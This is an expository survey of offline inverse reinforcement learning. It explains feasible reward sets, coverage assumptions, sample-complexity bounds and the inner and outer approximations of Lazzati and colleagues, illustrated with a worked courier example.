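# Solution Concepts and Provably Efficient Algorithms for Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning

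## Inferring a reward from a fixed dataset: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that presumably pursues it. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a person specifies the reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presented three algorithms and two uses for them, teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out which reward a natural system is optimising. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the name now covers both the problem and the methods for solving it.

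A learner could also copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward, which is called behavioural cloning. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give two reasons to infer the reward instead. A reward helps people explain and predict the demonstrator's behaviour, and it can still guide action after the environment changes, when a copied policy may no longer make sense.

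Taxi driving is an example of the first use. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. From these they inferred the penalty the drivers collectively placed on each kind of turn and road, measured in seconds of driving time. They also inferred a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made of many short streets and could not be read directly from the GPS traces.

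### A decision process without its reward

The standard model of the demonstrator's environment is a *finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP) without reward*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a horizon $H$ (the number of stages) and a transition model $p$, where $p_h(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state, action and stage.

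A courier makes the same two-stage trip every day. At stage 1 she is at the depot and chooses the motorway or the back road. The motorway leads to the ring road with probability 0.8 and into a traffic queue with probability 0.2, while the back road always leads to a village. At stage 2, wherever she is, she either delivers the parcel or gives up and rests. Her trip is an MDP without reward, with four states and $H = 2$.

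A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state at each stage. The courier's policy is to take the motorway and then deliver. Judging a policy requires a reward $r_h(s,a)$. Suppose that delivering is worth 1 from the ring road, 0.5 from the village, and 0 from the queue, because a delivery from there comes too late. Everything else is worth 0.

- The *return* $J(\pi; p, r)$ is the expected sum of rewards over all $H$ stages. The courier's is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$.
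- The *value function* $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from stage $h$ onwards, starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. At the depot it equals the return, 0.8.
- The *Q-function* $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. At the depot it is 0.8 for the motorway and 0.5 for the back road.
- The *advantage* is the difference, $A_h^\pi(s,a) = Q_h^\pi(s,a) - V_h^\pi(s)$. The back road has an advantage of $-0.3$.

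An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats, but the literature defines this in two ways. Lazzati and colleagues call a policy optimal if it achieves the highest possible return, written $J^*(p,r)$, from the starting distribution. We call this *optimal from the start*. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, also require that no action have a positive advantage in any state at any stage, including states that the agent never visits. We call this *optimal everywhere*. If the courier's policy is to rest in the village, but she never goes there, her return is still 0.8 and her policy is still optimal from the start. It is not optimal everywhere, because delivering in the village would have an advantage of 0.5.

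### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

An observer who knows everything except the reward, including the exact transition model and the courier's exact policy, still cannot tell what the courier wants. If every reward is zero, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including hers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding one fitting reward is trivial. Multiplying a fitting reward by any positive number gives another one. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) also mention a fitting reward that assigns 0 to whatever the expert does and $-1$ to everything else. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore don't remove this ambiguity.

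This matters because the fitting rewards don't all lead to the same decisions. The reward above, which is for useful deliveries, makes the courier's policy optimal, but so does one that gives 1 for taking the motorway and 0 for everything else. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a queue from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the first reward, the motorway is now worth 0.4 and the back road 0.5, so she should switch. Under the second, she should stay on the motorway, as she would if she simply copied her old behaviour. Whether a learned reward carries over to a changed environment therefore depends on which of the fitting rewards the learner chose.

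One remedy is more information. Watching the courier during the roadworks would separate these two rewards, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, list proposals of this sort, which draw on several environments, several experts or additional human feedback. They add that such information is not always available. The older remedy is a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both sort most such methods into three families:

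- Maximum-margin methods choose the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by as much as possible.
- Maximum-entropy methods treat the demonstrator as random, with better-rewarded paths exponentially more likely, and choose the reward that reproduces the average features of the observed paths without building in any further preference.
- Bayesian methods start from a prior over rewards and update it on the expert's actions, so that the output is a probability distribution over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed.

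Each rule adds an assumption that does not come from the observed behaviour and may be false. For example, Ziebart and colleagues object to the margin rule because, when demonstrations are imperfect, there is often no single reward that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. It is also hard to prove that an algorithm recovers the right reward when the problem does not determine a unique one, and Lazzati and colleagues (2024) say this ambiguity long held back the theory of IRL. The theory advanced once Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 estimating the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, the *feasible set*, instead of choosing one.

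### A record that the learner cannot extend

Most of the early work on that set assumed an *online* learner, which can explore the environment and ask the expert what to do in any state. Some of it assumed a simulator that can sample the next state for any action in any state. In many applications, neither is available. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) point out that an algorithm that explores with a real helicopter may damage it, and one that explores in traffic may hurt people.

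In the *offline* setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset. The taxi traces are one example, though an unusually easy one, because Ziebart and colleagues had a map of the road network and knew where every turn led. In the general offline problem, the transition model is also unknown, and the learner has to estimate it from the same data.

The form of the data varies a little between papers. *Offline Inverse RL* uses two datasets of complete trajectories. One comes from the *expert policy* $\pi^E$, whose goal the learner wants to infer. The other comes from a *behaviour policy* $\pi^b$, which may take actions that the expert avoids and so reveal more of the environment. In the courier's case, the second dataset could be the log of a colleague who sometimes takes the back road. Lazzati and colleagues assume that in every state the expert visits, the behaviour policy takes the expert's action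 at least some of the time. They say this assumption simplifies the analysis and could be dropped.

Zhao and colleagues use a single dataset. The behaviour policy chooses the actions, and each step also carries a label from the expert, either an action the expert would take in that state or a yes-or-no mark for whether the action just taken is one of the expert's. In both versions the behaviour policy may be the expert policy, in which case the dataset contains only the expert's own trajectories. Neither version includes rewards, which are available to the learner in ordinary offline RL.

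Three terms from ordinary offline RL carry over.

*Coverage*, or support, is the set of state-action-stage triples that the data-collecting policy visits with non-zero probability. The courier's trips cover three of the eight possible triples: the motorway at the depot, delivery from the ring road and delivery from the queue. A thousand more days of the same log would improve the estimate of how often the motorway jams, but would add no data on where the back road goes.

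Coverage also comes in degrees, since a policy may visit a triple very rarely. The usual measure compares the data with one particular policy $\pi$ that the learner cares about, and for this reason it has the name *single-policy concentrability*. Write $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ at stage $h$, and $S$ for the number of states. Zhao and colleagues ask for a constant $C^\star$ such that

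$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)} \le C^\star ,$$

reading $0/0$ as 0. If the colleague tosses a coin at the depot and then always delivers, each triple on the courier's route has a ratio of 2, because the colleague is there half as often as she is. If the colleague never takes the motorway, the ratio is infinite and no finite $C^\star$ exists. Some work on offline RL asks for a bound on every single ratio. The version here bounds only their average, which is a weaker demand.

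A *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct") promises that the error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, given enough samples. In ordinary RL the error is the return that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ gives up:

$$\Pr\left( J^*(p,r) - J(\hat\pi;p,r) \le \epsilon \right) \ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, an algorithm that plans the courier's trip must find a policy with a return of at least 0.75, and may fail on at most one dataset in a hundred. The *sample complexity* is the number of trajectories that suffices for this. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if that number grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and in the size of the problem. The same criteria apply to IRL, but they require a definition of "error" for an output that is a reward or a set of rewards.

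*Pessimism* means assuming the worst case wherever the data leave the answer uncertain. Suppose the depot's log holds 400 motorway trips with an average return of 0.8 and a single riverside lane trip that happened to return 1. A learner that compares only the averages will choose the lane. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations $n$ grows. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the motorway scores $0.8 - 0.05 = 0.75$ and the lane scores $1 - 1 = 0$, so the pessimistic learner chooses the motorway. Penalties in real algorithms have more terms but work in the same way. Because the penalty prevents poorly observed alternatives from being chosen by luck, data that cover a single good policy can be enough in ordinary offline RL.

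IRL requires more than that. Claiming that the courier's choice was optimal under some reward means comparing it with the roads she did not take, and her log has no data on those roads.

### Solution concepts

A *solution concept* is the object that an IRL algorithm has to output, together with the rule for when that output is correct. In ordinary RL hardly anyone needs the phrase, because the output is a policy and its return measures how good it is. In IRL the choice is open, and Lazzati and colleagues (2025) remark that different assumptions about how the expert relates to its reward lead different authors to estimate different rewards from the same expert policy. These are the main candidates:

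- The feasible set contains every reward under which the expert policy is optimal, in one or the other of the two senses above.
- The *sub-feasible* and *super-feasible* sets bracket the feasible set from inside and outside, the first with rewards that fit the expert under every transition model consistent with the covered data and the second with rewards that fit under at least one.
- A *reward mapping* is a function that turns any chosen value function and advantage function into a reward that fits, so that an estimate of the mapping stands in for an estimate of the set.
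- *Non-compatibility* gives each candidate reward a score, namely the return that the expert forgoes under it, and so replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a matter of degree.
- A different assumption about the demonstrator, usually that it chooses at random with a bias towards better actions, changes which rewards fit in the first place; Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that econometricians who study "dynamic discrete choice" have been working with the same probabilistic model under another name.

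## The set of all rewards that fit the expert, and why fixed data cannot identify it

Ng and Russell characterised the feasible set by a system of linear inequalities in 2000, but their algorithms used these inequalities to pick a single reward. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the set itself.

### The case for reporting the whole set

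Once the learner knows the environment and the expert policy exactly, more demonstrations cannot narrow the set. If the expert is optimal, the set contains the true reward, and Lazzati and colleagues (2025) describe all its members as equally plausible. If an algorithm returns just one of them, its user cannot tell how much of that choice came from the demonstrations.

The courier's feasible set contains both the reward for useful deliveries and the reward for taking the motorway. Her employer knows that she doesn't drive on the motorway for its own sake, and so could discard the motorway reward. If an algorithm had returned only the motorway reward, the employer would have no other reward to choose.

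Reporting the whole feasible set also simplifies the theory. Metelli and colleagues (2021) treat maximum margin, maximum entropy and similar methods as choice functions, each of which takes an IRL problem and returns one reward from its feasible set. Errors in the estimated set come only from imperfect knowledge of the environment and the expert, so bounding them doesn't require picking a choice function.

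Training a policy still requires choosing a single reward. Metelli and colleagues (2021) tested four choice functions on 200 randomly generated decision processes. Picking a reward at random from the estimated set improved with more samples, but it had more trouble reaching near-zero error than the three rules with a rationale, one of which was maximum entropy. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that, depending on the application, the reward that improves on an arbitrary feasible one may lie outside the feasible set.

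Transfer to a new environment is even harder to prove anything about. Metelli and colleagues (2021) assume that every reward that fits the expert in the old environment also fits what the expert would do in the new one. The courier's roadworks violate this assumption, because she would switch to the back road, while the motorway would still be optimal under the motorway reward. They consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, since watching an expert in one environment shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead collects demonstrations under several dynamics, actively choosing which to use next. Its guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics.

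These objections count against treating the set as a final answer about what to optimise, but the set still describes what the demonstrations establish.

### Two definitions of the feasible set

The two senses of "optimal" from the previous section give two feasible sets. Take an expert that always chooses the same action $\pi_h^E(s)$ in a given state and stage. The definition that Metelli and colleagues (2021) introduced requires the expert to be optimal everywhere:

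$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}} = \left\{ r : Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,\pi_h^E(s);p,r) \ge Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,a;p,r) \ \text{ for all } s, a, h \right\}.$$

Lazzati and colleagues (2024) replace it with a definition that only requires the expert to be optimal from the start:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}} = \left\{ r : J(\pi^E;p,r) = J^*(p,r) \right\}.$$

Every reward in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$ is also in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$, and the two sets are equal if the expert visits every state at every stage. Otherwise they can differ. For the courier who would rest in the village, the reward for useful deliveries is in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ but not in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$.

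Their Theorem 3.1 describes $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ in terms of individual actions. Consider all the policies $\bar\pi$ that agree with the expert in every state the expert visits and do anything at all elsewhere. A reward $r$ is in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ exactly when

$$Q_h^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi_h^E(s);p,r) \ge Q_h^{\bar\pi}(s,a;p,r)$$

for every such $\bar\pi$, every state $s$ that the expert visits at stage $h$, and every action $a$.

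The courier example shows why the theorem needs every $\bar\pi$ and not just the expert's own policy. Suppose again that her policy is to rest in the village. At the depot, the motorway is worth 0.8 whatever she would do in the village. The back road is worth 0 if she would rest there and 0.5 if she would deliver, so the motorway is better in both cases and the reward fits. If the value of a village delivery rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the motorway is still better under her own policy, by 0.8 to 0, but worse under a policy that delivers in the village, by 0.8 to 0.9. The new reward should not fit, and does not, because under it she could have earned 0.9 but earned only 0.8.

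What the expert would do in the village therefore doesn't affect whether a reward fits. The action that a fitting reward makes best there doesn't matter either, because an agent that follows the expert's route never reaches the village. But the amount of reward available in the village matters, because it determines whether the detour would have been worthwhile.

For $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$, the learner needs to know the expert's actions only in states the expert visits, which the expert's trajectories record. For $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$, it also needs to know what the expert would do in states the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) argue that this extra knowledge is unnecessary if the aim is to train a policy with the highest return from the same starting distribution.

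The stricter definition makes more sense for an online learner that can ask the expert any question. If the courier says she would deliver in the village, her answer rules out rewards under which resting there is strictly better. The definition of $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ does not use that evidence, but an offline dataset of her trips does not contain it anyway.

### Estimating the set with a simulator or by exploring

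The main online results all use $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$ and the same method. The learner samples transitions and expert actions, estimates the transition model and the expert policy from the counts, and returns the feasible set of the estimated problem. The remaining step is to prove that a small error in the estimated problem leads to a small error in the set.

Metelli and colleagues (2021) proved the first result of this kind using an explicit formula for the feasible rewards. They showed that for every reward in the true set, some reward in the estimated set differs from it by at most the sum of two errors. The first comes from mistaking an action the expert avoids for one it takes. The second comes from errors in the transition probabilities, multiplied by the values of the misjudged next states. If the expert is deterministic, one query in each state eliminates the first error,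 so only the transition probabilities remain to be learned.

They assumed a simulator of the environment (a *generative model*) and an expert they could query in any state. Sampling all states and actions uniformly is then enough for a PAC guarantee, which they believed was the first sample complexity result for IRL. Their second algorithm, TRAVEL, takes fewer samples of clearly inferior actions. On a chain of six states with ten actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

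Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the simulator and let the learner reach a state only by acting its way there from the start. Their algorithm, AceIRL, repeats four steps:

1. It computes, for each state, action and stage, how uncertain the reward still is. This uncertainty shrinks as visits accumulate.
2. It looks for the exploration policy that should most reduce the uncertainty about policies that could still be optimal.
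3. It follows that policy for a fixed number of episodes, recording transitions and expert actions.
4. It updates its estimates and stops if the remaining uncertainty, measured from the starting state, is small enough.

Lindner and colleagues also define when two sets of rewards are close. They require a kind of *recall*, meaning that every reward in the true set has a good counterpart in the estimated set, and *precision*, meaning that every reward in the estimated set has a good counterpart in the true one. With recall alone, an algorithm could succeed by returning the set of all rewards.

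AceIRL has the same worst-case sample bound as uniform sampling with a simulator, but it needed more samples in a test environment with four paths, only one of which led to a reward. AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring its policy's regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible policy. Uniform sampling with a simulator needed 1,900, and random exploration needed about 17,800.

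Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples any algorithm must use. They measure the error by the *Hausdorff distance* between the true set $\mathcal{R}$ and the estimated set $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\widehat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\left\{ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\inf_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat r) \right\}.$$

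Here $d(r,\hat r)$ is the largest difference between the two rewards at any state, action and stage, and all rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. The two terms are again recall and precision, each measured for the worst-matched reward. This distance is the error in their PAC guarantee.

Their main result is a *minimax lower bound*: for every PAC algorithm, there is an IRL problem on which it needs at least a certain number of samples on average. With $A$ the number of actions, and for $\delta \le 1/32$, $S \ge 9$, $A \ge 2$ and $H \ge 12$, that number is

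$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\frac{1}{5}S\right).$$

If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, $H^3$ falls to $H^2$ and the constant becomes $1/512$. The bound holds even if the learner already knows the expert policy, so the samples are needed only to learn the environment.

Each term in the bracket comes from a different kind of hard problem. For the $\log(1/\delta)$ term, one of the actions the expert avoids is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to a particular state, and the learner has to identify that action. For the $S$ term, each avoided action slightly raises the probability of some next states and lowers that of others, and the learner has to distinguish between exponentially many such patterns.

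The $S$ term comes from estimating the whole set. With one fixed reward, the learner only needs the average value of the next state after each action, which is a single number, but covering all the feasible rewards at once requires the full distribution over next states. The bound therefore grows with $S^2$ when $S$ is large. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) show that the feasible set cannot be estimated efficiently in large state spaces, even when the environment has a simple linear structure.

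Metelli and colleagues (2023) also prove that sampling evenly requires a number of samples that grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. The actual numbers can still be far apart. For $S=10$, $A=2$, $H=12$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the lower bound is about 14,500 samples, while their theorem guarantees that about 3.6 billion are enough.

| Work | Access to the environment | What must be within $\epsilon$ | Sufficient samples, without logarithmic factors |
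|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues (2021) | Simulator | Optimal Q-functions in a known target environment, for one chosen reward from each set | $\dfrac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma')^2(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$ |
| Lindner and colleagues | Exploration from the start | Performance of the resulting policies from the starting state, for every reward in each set | $\dfrac{H^5R_{\max}^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$ |
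| Metelli and colleagues (2023) | Simulator | The rewards themselves, for every reward in each set | $\dfrac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\dfrac{1}{\delta}+S\right)$ |

The 2021 result is for an infinite horizon, with a reward $t$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^t$ in the source environment and $\gamma'^t$ in the target, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to $H$. $R_{\max}$ is the largest allowed reward. The error criteria differ, so the smaller power of $H$ in the last row does not mean that the 2023 algorithm is better.

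Metelli and colleagues (2023) also give a reason for not restricting the set. Without extra restrictions, a small error in the estimated problem always causes only a small error in the set. This fails if the learner admits only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action, a common restriction in practice. They construct a case where the true and estimated sets stay at least 1 apart, however small the error in the transition probabilities. Something similar happens if the learner requires the same reward at every stage. If it requires the expert's action to be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin, the estimated set can be empty.

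The feasible set is still a target in newer work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) bounds how far a reward recovered from a dataset can lie from this set. That bound corresponds to the precision half of the Hausdorff distance.

### An unseen action that changes the answer

All these online guarantees rely on the learner being able to try the actions that the expert avoids. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) use a small decision process in one of their proofs that shows what happens when it can't. This is the *two-action example*:

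- The horizon is 2, and every episode starts in state $s_0$.
- Action $a_1$ always leads to state $s_1$.
- Action $a_2$ leads to state $s_2$ with probability $q$ and to $s_1$ otherwise.
- The expert always plays $a_1$.

One possible reward gives 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$ and 0 in $s_1$, whatever the action. The expert's return is $1 + 0 = 1$, and playing $a_2$ would return $1 + q$. If $q=0$, both actions lead to $s_1$ and the reward fits the expert. If $q=1$, playing $a_2$ would return 2, which is more than the expert's return, so the reward does not fit.

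In both cases, the expert always starts in $s_0$, takes $a_1$ and ends in $s_1$, so collecting more expert trajectories adds no information about $q$.

The whole feasible set changes with $q$, not just the verdict on this reward. For rewards that depend only on the state at stage 2, playing $a_1$ at the start is optimal exactly when

$$r_1(s_0,a_1) - r_1(s_0,a_2) \ \ge\ q\,\bigl(r_2(s_2)-r_2(s_1)\bigr).$$

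The reward above satisfies this for $q=0$ and fails for $q=1$. Another reward gives 0.5 for playing $a_2$ at the start, 1 for reaching $s_1$, and 0 otherwise. It fails for $q=0$, because $a_2$ then earns the extra 0.5 and still reaches $s_1$, but it fits for $q=1$, where $a_2$ gives up 1 to gain 0.5. So neither feasible set contains the other, and a learner cannot avoid error by always returning the smaller one.

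No algorithm that sees only the expert's data can guarantee an error below $1/8$. For $q=1$, the reward in the example violates the inequality by 1. Since the inequality involves four entries of the reward, at least one of them must change by $1/4$ or more to make the reward fit. The feasible sets for $q=0$ and $q=1$ are therefore at least $1/4$ apart in Hausdorff distance, and no estimate can be closer than $1/8$ to both. The algorithm has the same output distribution in both environments, so for any $\epsilon$ below $1/8$, its error must exceed $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1/2$ in one of them, however large the dataset. This holds for both definitions of the feasible set.

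Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, neither $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$ nor $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ is learnable under partial coverage, meaning that the expert misses some states at some stages and the behaviour policy misses some triples of state, action and stage. In the limit of infinite data, the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly at the covered triples and knows nothing about them elsewhere. It therefore cannot distinguish between transition models that agree on the covered triples, and these models can have different feasible sets, as those with $q=0$ and $q=1$ do.

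Moving from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$ to $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ thus removes the need to know what the expert would do in states it never visits, but the learner still needs the transition probabilities for actions the expert doesn't take. This requirement is slightly weaker than full coverage, because a triple that no policy can reach from the start doesn't affect any policy's return.

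A behaviour policy that sometimes plays $a_2$ would remove the difficulty in the two-action example. After 400 tries of $a_2$, the observed frequency of $s_2$ would usually be within 0.05 of $q$. In a larger environment, this remedy requires data on every action that could matter in any state the agent could reach, and an offline learner cannot collect the missing data.

An offline learner can still be certain about some rewards without the missing data, and the definitions of the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets rely on this. For example, a reward of 1 in $s_1$ and 0 everywhere else fits the expert for every value of $q$, because $a_2$ can only lead away from $s_1$.

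## Inner and outer approximations of the feasible set

A learner that has never seen $a_2$ can also safely reject some rewards. For example, a reward of 1 for playing $a_2$ at the start and 0 for everything else doesn't fit the expert for any $q$. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) base their solution concepts on which rewards a learner can safely accept or reject. They propose learning the largest learnable set of rewards inside the feasible set and the smallest learnable set containing it, instead of the feasible set itself.

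Unless we say otherwise, the feasible set in this section is $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$, the rewards under which the expert is optimal from the start. We write it as $\mathcal{R}_p$ to show that it depends on the transition model $p$. The expert is again deterministic.

### Transition models that agree on the covered data

Write $\mathcal{Z}^b$ for the coverage of the behaviour policy. Even unlimited data cannot rule out a transition model that agrees with $p$ on $\mathcal{Z}^b$, so the models that remain possible are

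$$[p] = \left\{ p' : p'_h(\cdot|s,a) = p_h(\cdot|s,a) \ \text{ for all } (s,a,h)\in\mathcal{Z}^b \right\}.$$

The courier's own log has no trips on the back road, so in the models in $[p]$ that road may lead to the ring road, the queue, the village or any mixture of them. In every one of these models, the motorway leads to the ring road with probability 0.8 and to the queue with probability 0.2.

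The true model $p$ is always in $[p]$. Since the behaviour policy's coverage includes the expert's, all models in $[p]$ have the same transition probabilities for the actions the expert takes in the states it visits. The expert's return under a candidate reward is therefore the same in all of them, and only the returns of other policies can vary.

### The sub-feasible and super-feasible sets

The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit the expert under every model in $[p]$. The *super-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit under at least one. In symbols,

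$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p'\in[p]} \mathcal{R}_{p'}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p'\in[p]} \mathcal{R}_{p'}.$$

Since $p$ is in $[p]$, we have $\mathcal{R}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_p \subseteq \mathcal{R}^{\cup}$. We also call $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ the inner set and $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ the outer set.

There are usually infinitely many models in $[p]$, but testing a reward doesn't require going through them one by one. Write $\bar Q_h(s,a;p',r)$ for the expected reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$ and then acting as well as possible, except that the agent takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits. A reward $r$ is in the inner set exactly when

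$$Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,\pi_h^E(s);p,r) \ \ge\ \max_{p'\in[p]} \bar Q_h(s,a;p',r)$$

for every state $s$ that the expert visits at stage $h$ and every other action $a$. It is in the outer set exactly when the same inequalities hold with a minimum in place of the maximum. The maximum comes from assuming that every uncovered action leads to the best possible next state under $r$, and the minimum from assuming that it leads to the worst. For a given reward, one model attains all the minima at once, so it is enough to check the inequalities separately. The paper's two estimation algorithms, IRLO and PIRLO, compute bounds of this kind by working backwards from the last stage.

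Under the reward for useful deliveries, the courier's own return is 0.8. At best, the back road could lead to the ring road, where a delivery is worth 1, so the reward is not in the inner set. At worst, it could lead to the queue, where a delivery is worth 0, so the reward is in the outer set. Her log therefore does not determine whether this reward is feasible. The reward of 1 for taking the motorway is in the inner set, because under it the back road could not be the better choice, wherever it led.

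Every reward in the inner set is guaranteed to fit the courier's behaviour, but it may not be her true reward. If she is optimal, her true reward must be in the outer set, but it may not be in the inner one. The inner set is never empty, since it always contains the reward that is 0 everywhere and the reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and $-1$ to all others.

### When the two sets coincide

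If the behaviour policy covers every triple, $p$ is the only model in $[p]$, and the inner, feasible and outer sets are equal. As before, this equality does not require data on triples that no policy can reach, or on transitions after the last stage, since no reward follows those transitions.

Suppose the courier's colleague tosses a coin at the depot and then always delivers. He never rests, so he leaves some triples uncovered, all in the last stage. His log contains trips on the back road, all of which end in the village. Under the reward for useful deliveries, the back road now has a value of 0.5 in every model in $[p]$. This is below 0.8, so the reward is now in the inner set.

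The inner and outer sets can differ even when the data include every *state* that some policy can reach. In the two-action example with $q=0$, no policy can reach $s_2$, so the expert's trajectories include every reachable state at each stage. The sets still differ because the learner doesn't know that $a_2$ leads to $s_1$. A remark in the paper's proof of Theorem 3.2 implies that they would be equal in such a case, but the theorem holds without that remark.

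### Both sets in the two-action example

Suppose the learner has only the expert's trajectories. They cover $a_1$ in $s_0$ at stage 1 and $a_1$ in $s_1$ at stage 2.

At stage 2 no further state follows, so the missing transitions don't matter there. Both sets simply require the expert's action to be at least as good as the alternative:

$$r_2(s_1,a_1) \ge r_2(s_1,a_2).$$

At stage 1, the learner has to compare $a_1$ with an action it has never seen. We defined the example so that $a_2$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$, but the learner doesn't know this, and any state may follow $a_2$, including $s_0$. Let $v(s')$ be the value of being in state $s'$ at stage 2. For $s_1$ it is $r_2(s_1,a_1)$, and for $s_0$ and $s_2$, which the expert never visits at that stage, it is the larger of the two action rewards. The inner set requires

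$$r_1(s_0,a_1) + r_2(s_1,a_1) \ \ge\ r_1(s_0,a_2) + \max_{s'} v(s'),$$

and the outer set requires

$$r_1(s_0,a_1) + r_2(s_1,a_1) \ \ge\ r_1(s_0,a_2) + \min_{s'} v(s').$$

Here are the verdicts on five rewards. Each reward is 0 wherever the table gives no other value.

| Reward | Return of $a_1$ | Best case for $a_2$ | Worst case for $a_2$ | Fits for $q=0$ / $q=1$ | Sets that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
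| 1 in $s_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes / yes | Inner and outer |
| 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes / no | Outer only |
| 0.5 for $a_2$ at the start, 1 in $s_1$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | no / yes | Outer only |
| 0.5 for $a_2$ at the start, $-1$ in $s_0$ at stage 2 | 0 | 0.5 | $-0.5$ | no / no | Outer only |
| 1 for $a_2$ at the start | 0 | 1 | 1 | no / no | Neither |

The reward with $-1$ in $s_0$ does not fit for any $q$, because $a_2$ always earns 0.5 and $a_1$ earns nothing. It is in the outer set because it would fit if $a_2$ led back to $s_0$, and the expert's trajectories do not rule that out.

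The two thresholds differ by $\max v - \min v$, so the missing data matter most for rewards that give the stage-2 states very different values. If all three states have the same value, the thresholds are equal and the learner can always decide whether the reward is feasible. Action $a_2$ might also lead to $s_1$, so the maximum is at least $r_2(s_1,a_1)$. Every reward in the inner set must therefore give $a_1$ at least as much immediate reward as $a_2$, which is one of the limits of expert-only data.

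If the behaviour policy sometimes plays $a_2$, both inequalities turn into

$$r_1(s_0,a_1) + r_2(s_1,a_1) \ \ge\ r_1(s_0,a_2) + (1-q)\,v(s_1) + q\,v(s_2),$$

and the inner and outer sets both equal the feasible set.

### Why no learnable set is closer

Lazzati and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ is the tightest learnable subset of the feasible set and $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ is its tightest learnable superset. A set is learnable if some algorithm has a PAC guarantee for it, for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ and under some suitable measure of distance. The formal version of the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states that policy visits, so the learner only has to learn the transition model.

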